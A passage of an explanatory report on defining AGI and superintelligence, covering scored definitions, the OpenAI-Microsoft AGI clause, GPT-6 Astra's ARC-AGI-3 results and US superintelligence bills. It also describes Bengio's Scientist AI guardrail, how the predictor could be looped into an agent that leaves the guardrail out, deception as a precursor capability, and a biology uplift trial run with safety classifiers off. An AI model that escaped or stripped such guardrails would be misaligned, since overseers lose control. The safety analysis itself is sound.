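Gwern's argument implies that a system that can't act will learn less and be less useful. Bengio and colleagues reply that it could still choose experiments for people to run, by estimating how much each result would reduce its uncertainty. For example, an experiment can decide between two equally likely theories if they predict opposite results, but not if they predict the same one. This recovers much of the benefit that the learner got from choosing its own doses, but only as fast as people can run the experiments. The reply works well for science but poorly for jobs that consist of acting, such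 as running a warehouse.

Bengio and colleagues accept that competing companies may build agents anyway. They propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the harm from an agent's next action and blocks it if the risk is too high. An automatic check causes much less delay than a human one. But they say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, so it could be expensive, and a company that skipped it would save money. They think treaties and regulation are also necessary, and hope countries will agree on limits more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents.

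The hardest objection to a Scientist AI is that it can easily be turned into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how somebody could do this by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results. As defences, they propose tight security, the law and another copy of the system acting as a guardrail. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on the predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions among current research directions.

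The proposal is therefore further from a pure oracle than it first appears. Any agent LawZero builds would keep its goals in separate code that people can inspect, on top of a predictor that is supposed to have no goals. This would be an improvement over an agent whose goals are hidden in its training, but anyone who obtained a copy of the predictor could write different code around it and leave out the guardrail.

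## Scored definitions, contracts and the claim that AGI has arrived (2025 and 2026)

By the autumn of 2025, language models could pass hard exams and finish programming tasks that take a skilled person hours, but people still had no agreed way to tell whether any of these models was AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving each system a score out of 100. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. Marcus had rejected earlier claims that AGI had arrived.

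### Ten domains and a mark out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They test for this with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which most of the main IQ tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory from about a century of ability tests by finding which results tend to rise and fall together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten of the broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and count it as an AGI if it scores 100.

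| Domain (10 points each) | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
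| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

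A third of the 30-point gain came from images and sound, which the graded version of GPT-4 couldn't handle at all. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories, the amnesia that Matuschak had noticed in 2023. Of GPT-5's 43 missing points, 10 were for memory storage and 7 were for speed, which includes reaction time and skill with a mouse.

The framework describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which scores rival definitions of AGI, rates this approach highly for naming its comparison group precisely and building on established human tests. The one ambiguity it finds is whether a system that does well only when prompted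 may pass.

The standard covers cognitive ability but leaves out physical skill and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the score doesn't directly predict automation. They use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also think some dangerous systems, such as one that can run a complex cyber-attack on a power grid, may arrive before AGI.

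### Which average suits generality

Adding up the domains lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Imagine a system that scores 90% in nine domains and 1% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

(9 × 90 + 1) ÷ 10 ≈ 81%,

so it seems to be most of the way to AGI. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is much lower:

(90⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 57%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot keep new information between sessions is generally intelligent, whatever its total score. The total also depends on the choice to weight all ten domains equally. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall with no long-term memory storage would be severely limited,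 and they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the same scores. It uses a family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p),

where each s is a domain score and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down almost to nothing. The imaginary system above would get only 9%. Using an earlier version of the GPT-5 results, which added up to 58%, Fourati gets 58% for the arithmetic mean, 16% for the geometric and 0% for the harmonic. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

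The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles GPT-5's memory storage score of zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so Fourati replaces that score with a tiny positive number. With 1% in place of the zero, the geometric mean of the scores in the table is about 39%. With 0.0001% it is about 15%, although nobody can measure memory that finely. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose to 30%, its arithmetic mean would go from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would jump to 54%.

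Fourati also points out that the 24% is close to the scores of about 10% and 18% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak support, because those puzzles barely test long-term memory, the main cause of the low figure.

Even so, the geometric mean is closer to the ordinary idea of generality, which is about the range of tasks a system can do. The ten domains are mostly abilities that tasks require. If half of all jobs require people to remember what happened last week, a system that can't will fail at half of them, however good it is at mathematics. Taking ten points off its score understates that gap. But a geometric mean can also be too harsh. It would put a blind mathematics professor's general intelligence at zero because she would score zero for visual processing. Before multiplying the scores, we need to know which abilities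 a general system can't do without, and we can't learn that from a theory of how human abilities vary together.

The choice of average affects only how far away AGI appears to be, because under any of the averages a system gets 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Grading a newer model would raise the question of whether notes count as memory, because a model that writes notes to itself and searches them later could recall an address it was given that morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't regard a searchable database as a substitute for learning from experience. But people also rely on diaries and shopping lists, and a test that scores only the answer can't distinguish looking something up from remembering it. A fair test would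 probably have to use things that are hard to write down, such as a skill that improves with practice.

### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft contracts

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A well-educated adult doesn't outperform surgeons, electricians and tax lawyers at their own jobs, so a system could match that adult, scoring 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, and still fall well short of the charter's definition. A system could also meet the charter's definition but score below 100%, for example because it couldn't tell which of two musical notes is higher.

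The charter doesn't define "most". Suppose that 60 people in a town do physical jobs for $30,000 a year each, and 40 do office jobs for $60,000. A machine that outperforms all the office workers does better than people at 57% of the work measured by pay, but only 40% measured by number of workers. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, adds that the value of work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Machines could also change that value. If they made legal drafting almost free, it would be a smaller share of economically valuable work, and machines would have to outperform people at more of the remaining jobs to reach "most".

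A loose definition of AGI matters more when money depends on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft used the term. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. For years afterwards, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement.

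In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test the year before. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could begin to check this, but profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone makes billions without being generally intelligent. Profit also depends on competition. Two companies with equally capable systems might undercut each other until neither could earn $100 billion, whereas a company with a monopoly on one narrow drug-discovery program might earn that much.

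In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could no longer make the decision alone, but the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition hadn't changed.

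Two months later Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. That is a reasonable inference from the announcement, since the new terms seem to substitute fixed dates for a milestone the companies might have fought over.

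### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February, argues that it does. Its four writers are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. This went further than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that models had achieved the most important parts of AGI.

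Chen and colleagues don't rely on one decisive test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

- The *Turing-test* tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The *expert* tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The *superhuman* tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

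They think the leading language models have passed the first two. They don't require the third for general intelligence, because very few people would pass it. They argue that we judge one another the same way, since nobody asks a colleague to be good at everything before calling them intelligent.

That comparison has a weakness. Human abilities tend to go together, so we can safely assume that a student who wins an olympiad medal also remembers yesterday's lesson and can find her way home. Fourati notes that psychologists find this pattern throughout their test results and call it the "positive manifold". Because of it, a few tests are good evidence of a person's other abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, a combination hardly ever found in people. A medal is therefore much weaker evidence of a model's other abilities, and testers have to check them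 one by one.

Chen and colleagues, who regard many features of human thought as inessential, could reply that a person with severe amnesia may still be highly intelligent. This is a good reply if the question is whether a system has general intelligence at all, but it doesn't show that the system matches a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues graded in 2025 don't meet the standard of a well-educated adult, because that standard covers the whole profile.

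The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Someone can agree that a model has some general intelligence, in that it isn't limited to one kind of problem, and still deny that it has reached the level of ability they call AGI.

In their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and two colleagues say that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. He and Davis made largely the same complaint in 2023, but the examples had to change because newer models had become good at much of the mathematics that earlier ones got wrong. Flexibility is hard to measure without turning it into another benchmark. The best evidence would come from people using the models for unfamiliar work and recording how often they fail.

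In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism, a theory of mind based on what a system does. Searle's Chinese room argument was aimed at the same idea. Neither objection affects whether a model meets a definition that covers only what it can do.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying at the same briefing, "For me personally,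 I do think we're there". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

Others with a stake in the matter disagreed. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, wrote that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also thought it was "sort of" here or at least close. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but one such failure would refute only the claim that Astra matches *every* human ability. The charter's definition is about most economically valuable work, so a system could meet it despite many trivial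 failures.

Brockman put particular weight on Astra's ability to operate a computer, which bears on the charter's requirement of autonomy. The range of things Astra can do is a weaker reason to single it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests (65.7 against 61.2). Claude Fable 5.1 also scores higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, when both models may use tools (65.0% against 57.2%). If Astra's range makes it AGI, Claude Fable 5.1 is probably AGI too.

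Much of the argument was about a test called ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into simple turn-based games it has never seen. The model gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores came from different harnesses, the programs that pass the game's state to the model and collect its moves.

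In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for the model. It also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so that Astra can build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
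| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort explains very little of the gap between the two headline scores, although they come from different effort settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also corrects a widespread comparison, which The Next Web had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

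The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same conditions. But the adapter score seems more relevant for judging what Astra can do for its users. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody would test people by wiping their memory after every move and leaving them only their notes. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass in the Standard harness as well. That is reasonable to ask of a machine, but it is stricter than anything in the human test.

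ARC Prize compared Astra's efficiency with that of about 500 members of the public with no special experience of puzzles. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median includes only people who completed the level, which makes the result more impressive.

ARC Prize still says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas much human work has neither. Passing 100 randomly chosen games would be good evidence that a system could learn other games of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it could learn to run a school.

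### Six definitions applied to one model

The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), says that Astra meets the definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. That definition covers systems that are effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. The charter's definition is almost the opposite, since it requires high autonomy and the ability to do most kinds of valuable work. The table compares both definitions with four other standards. A dash means no result exists.

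| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Effective in a specific domain, under close supervision | Forrester's own assessment | Yes, according to Forrester |
| Chen and colleagues, expert tier | Expert performance in several fields, with competent practical reasoning | 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems and 96.0% on graduate-level science questions | Probably, since they thought earlier models did |
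| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | — | — |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level in all ten domains | — | — |
| ARC Prize | Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Not shown; ARC Prize makes no such claim |
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on a test of computer use, 59.3% on office tasks and 41.4% on multi-step workflows | Not shown |

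The dashes mark missing tests, and somebody could fill them in fairly soon. Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks, for example, need only a patient grader. The charter's definition is harder to test. OpenAI's tables compare Astra's 41.4% on workflows only with other models' scores, so although the score sounds poor, they don't show whether office workers would do better. Someone would have to decide how much each job counts, then compare Astra with workers in a great many jobs.

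### Whether "AGI" means anything definite

Rebecca Johnson goes further than asking for more tests. She doesn't believe, on the public evidence, that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That seems a better reason to withhold a verdict than to say no, since "Astra is not AGI" is as unclear as "Astra is AGI" if the word has no settled meaning. But her objection counts against Brockman, because he announced an era without saying which definition he had in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes stating the definition first and then judging the claim by it.

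The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees with people who think the confusion makes the term worthless. He argues that a destination with vague boundaries seems well defined only from far away. From an aeroplane 200 kilometres away, London is a single patch of light, and "going to London" seems clear. Close to the edge of the city, people can argue about whether a particular suburb belongs to it, but that doesn't mean London doesn't exist or that the aeroplane hasn't moved. Similarly, researchers in 1997 could talk about AGI without much trouble because every system was obviously far from it. The arguments over Astra are partly a sign of how much closer the models have come.

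Irving's reply works well against the complaint that AGI has no exact boundary, since most useful words don't have one. It works less well when people use the word to mean different things. Matching a well-educated adult's mental abilities, learning any skill efficiently, and outperforming people at most paid work are different achievements, and a system can get closer to one without getting much closer to another. This is partly why forecasts for different definitions are decades apart. A claim that AGI is near may be right under one definition and badly wrong under another.

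A company or government can often avoid the term AGI. Before Astra's release, OpenAI judged that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in the company's safety rules. Fried describes this threshold as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, without having to decide whether the model was AGI.

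## Superintelligence in law and politics (2025 and 2026)

OpenAI avoided the question of definition with Astra, but a law that bans superintelligence has to define it so that courts and developers know what the ban covers. Since 2025, American politicians have used the word for a machine that could overthrow the government and, by presidential order, for every kind of AI.

### The call for a prohibition

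In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

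This definition is about as demanding as Bostrom's. Because the machine must beat *all* humans, a tester would have to compare it with the best person at each task. Someone would also have to decide how big a lead is "significant" and how many failures "essentially all" allows. The Statement could leave these details open because it is a public appeal and no prosecutor has to apply it.

Another difficulty is that the Statement calls for a ban on *development*, but testers can measure a system's abilities only once it has been at least partly built. A law would need warning signs that officials can check earlier. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026), which quotes that call among its findings, would halt construction of new AI data centres. Inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than they can measure intelligence, but halting construction would also hold back much harmless AI.

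### What a regulator would have to measure

A month before the Statement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that works autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, at least matches human performance in most domains, and may be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. AI that could easily be modified to have all three features also counts. An oracle lacks the autonomy, but it might still count if someone could easily make it autonomous by running it in a loop.

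The bill would not ban anything based on that definition. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation, the programme would test advanced systems and help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violators. The bill counts a system as "advanced" if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials can check that number from a developer's records, but the same amount of computing produces more capable systems as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers could reach the same ability three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. The text published by the U.S. Congress lets the energy secretary propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress approves it by law.

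Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary of the bill, applied the word to AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September the wording had changed. The press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

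The earlier wording would cover much of what people call AGI, since a machine only has to equal humans, and "a broad range" might be 30 domains out of 100. The later wording is stricter, but it still doesn't specify which humans the machine has to beat. Suppose regulators agree on a list of 100 domains and find that a model beats the average adult in 80 of them, the average professional in 45 and the best person in the world in 5. The model exceeds human performance in most domains only if the comparison is with the average adult. Whether its developers have committed a serious crime therefore depends on a comparison that the press release doesn't specify.

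A system also counts as superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". This part of the definition doesn't require broad abilities, so it might cover a system that was good only at designing viruses. Nobody can directly test whether a system meets this part, and the answer also depends on how well people can defend themselves. A model might meet it one year but not the next because hospitals and power companies had fixed their software.

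Regulators would therefore have to rely on stand-ins for superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Testers can measure help with weapons fairly well by giving one group of volunteers the system and another only a search engine, then having experts compare their plans. Deception is harder to use as a test because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. An agent that edits the program around its own model arguably already modifies its functions. Unless the bill requires these abilities to be fairly strong, it could ban many systems already on sale, although Casar said it wouldn't pause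 all AI.

The vagueness matters because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Under the bill's permit system, Roll Call reports, companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public release. Vagueness is less of a problem there because the department could reject a borderline system without having to prove in court that it was superintelligent.

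The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though some current employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thought the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a similar proposal in Britain and reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries too.

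### Executive Order 14434

Six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording, and the order doesn't change which technologies federal law covers.

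In the order, SI includes everything that federal law already defines as AI. That definition, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401, covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It has no minimum level of ability, so even a program that makes poor predictions counts as SI.

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of SI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* adds that he had to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the statutory definition of AI. News reports from the weekend of the deadline discuss Trump's campaign for the term but mention no submitted definition. Kratsios may have submitted one privately, since the order didn't require him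 to publish it.

He had two main options. He could keep the broad definition, but then "super" would add nothing. Or he could restrict SI to the most advanced systems, which would be closer to the older sense but would leave agencies needing another word for everything else. If Congress then replaced the statutory definition of AI with the narrower one, existing rules might no longer cover simpler systems. According to Mondaq, many contract requirements, reporting duties and grant programmes rely on the current definition.

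### The reasons for the new name, and the resistance to it

Trump's objection to the word "artificial" predates the order. At an AI summit in July 2025, he said the technology was "not 'artificial,' it's genius" (The New Republic, *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI*). At the United Nations in September 2026, he complained that "artificial" made it "sound fake". The word can mean "fake", as in artificial flowers, but it can also mean "made by people", as in artificial light, which is real light. John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth, where the term "artificial intelligence" comes from, used the word in much the same way.

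The White House gave a more substantial reason in its fact sheet, which MeriTalk quotes. It said the new name conveys the "true capabilities" of today's technology, whereas "artificial intelligence" implies that the machines only imitate or automate human intelligence. This is fair for the best systems, some of which do things no human can, but the order applies the name to every system in the statutory definition, including the weakest. The name would make more sense if Kratsios chose the narrower definition.

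The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the order as part of an attempt to improve AI's poor public image. The name seems an odd choice for that purpose, because people who have followed the debate associate "superintelligence" with human extinction more than any other kind of AI. Croxton (2026) writes in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's own social network, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes were for "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

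The double meaning soon caused confusion in a political argument. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump as telling the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Casar replied the next day that experts warned superintelligence could kill countless people, and added, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it." Trump had just proposed the word as a name for AI in general, while Casar meant the machines that his bill would ban. They do disagree about policy, since Trump also rejected calls to slow AI down, but Trump's remark doesn't show that he wants a machine able to disempower humanity.

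California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 30 September requiring state agencies to keep using "Artificial Intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it, unless the law requires otherwise. In the order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, Newsom accuses those behind the renaming of failing to act on "well-documented emerging security and safety risks". A program sold to both governments may now be called SI in federal documents and AI in state ones.

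On 28 November, the day Kratsios's proposal was due, Trump extended the campaign to the private sector. Angry at a Fox News presenter who kept saying "artificial", he wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", meaning "super intelligence". The SEC regulates financial markets and public companies' disclosures. Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* reports that Trump gave no timetable and that the commission had not commented.

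According to The Straits Times, the SEC could issue guidance or have its staff question companies that use the old term. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it under the First Amendment as compelled speech. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* cites a similar complaint from Billy Binion, a reporter for the magazine *Reason*, who noted that people had criticised progressives for policing language. In 2024 the SEC also fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, and a rule that made a firm describe its chatbot to investors as "super intelligence" would seem to require similar exaggeration.

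### "Personal" and "humanist" superintelligence

Companies had already been using "superintelligence" more loosely. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called *Personal Superintelligence*. He described an AI that knows its user deeply, understands their goals and helps achieve them, perhaps through glasses that pick up what the user sees and hears. He contrasted this with superintelligence that a central authority would use to automate all valuable work.

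Zuckerberg's phrase "personal superintelligence" mostly describes whom the system serves. It includes close knowledge of one person, which other definitions of superintelligence don't require, but it doesn't specify a level of ability. A good assistant with a long memory could fit the description without outperforming an expert at anything. The word "personal" also doesn't limit what the system can do. A machine able to help millions of people achieve almost any goal would need very broad abilities, and some of those people would have harmful goals.

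Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He meant very advanced AI that always serves people, usually by working on particular problems such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. He explicitly excluded unbounded, highly autonomous systems. Morris and colleagues would class a "medical superintelligence" of this kind as superhuman narrow AI, alongside AlphaFold, so it need not be a superintelligence in their sense.

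Suleyman's definition is more informative than Zuckerberg's because it limits both breadth and autonomy, and testers can check those limits. But it also requires that the system *always* serve people, which makes safety part of the definition. A system that escaped human control would therefore not have been humanist superintelligence. Microsoft would still have to show that whatever it built met the definition.

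### A spam filter and a frontier agent

A spam filter and a leading software agent show how far apart these definitions are. A typical filter learns from messages that people have already marked as junk. Suppose that half of all messages are spam, and that the word "lottery" appears in 5% of spam but only 0.1% of other messages. The chance that a message containing the word is spam is then

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 98%,

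so the filter moves it to the junk folder. That is a prediction followed by a decision that changes a virtual environment, for an objective that people set, which is what the statutory definition of AI asks for. The statute also mentions building models from data by automated analysis, so an older filter that only follows a hand-written list of banned words might not qualify.

The agent in the table is a system like GPT-6 Astra, with tools for running code and operating a computer. Its entries are judgements, because nobody has tested such a system against most of these definitions.

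| Definition of superintelligence | Spam filter | Frontier agent of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Very probably not; it would have to beat the best people at essentially everything |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | No | Arguable; it can work autonomously, but its level in most domains is unclear |
| Sanders and Casar, first summary | No | Probably, if it only has to match an average adult |
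| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | No | Depends on which humans it has to exceed |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes, if it learns from data | Yes |
| Meta's "personal superintelligence" | No | Perhaps, if it knows its user well |
| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" | No | Only within set limits and under human control |

Courts could probably handle the different uses of the term, because a statute normally defines its own terms. If the Sanders and Casar bill passed, an executive order that called a spam filter super intelligence would not make it a crime to build one. Opinion pollsters have a harder job, because someone who answers "Should the government ban super intelligence?" may be thinking of a machine that could overthrow the government or of the new federal website that answers questions about passports. The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support one of its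 two conditions for lifting a ban. To measure that support, pollsters would now have to describe the kind of machine they mean.

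## Which risk arguments need which kind of system

The Sanders and Casar bill lists the ability to help with weapons and the ability to deceive people among the precursors of superintelligence. A system could cause serious harm in either way just by producing text, even if it were worse than most adults at nearly everything else. Other risk arguments apply only to an agent, or to a great many agents together, and some apply only to a real superintelligence. For each argument, it helps to identify the least capable system for which it holds.

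### Help with weapons

Someone who wants to build a weapon already has a goal and can act in the physical world, so the AI only has to supply knowledge. An oracle would be enough, even a narrow one that knew only biology or chemistry. It is still unclear how much a beginner could do in a real laboratory with answers alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off.

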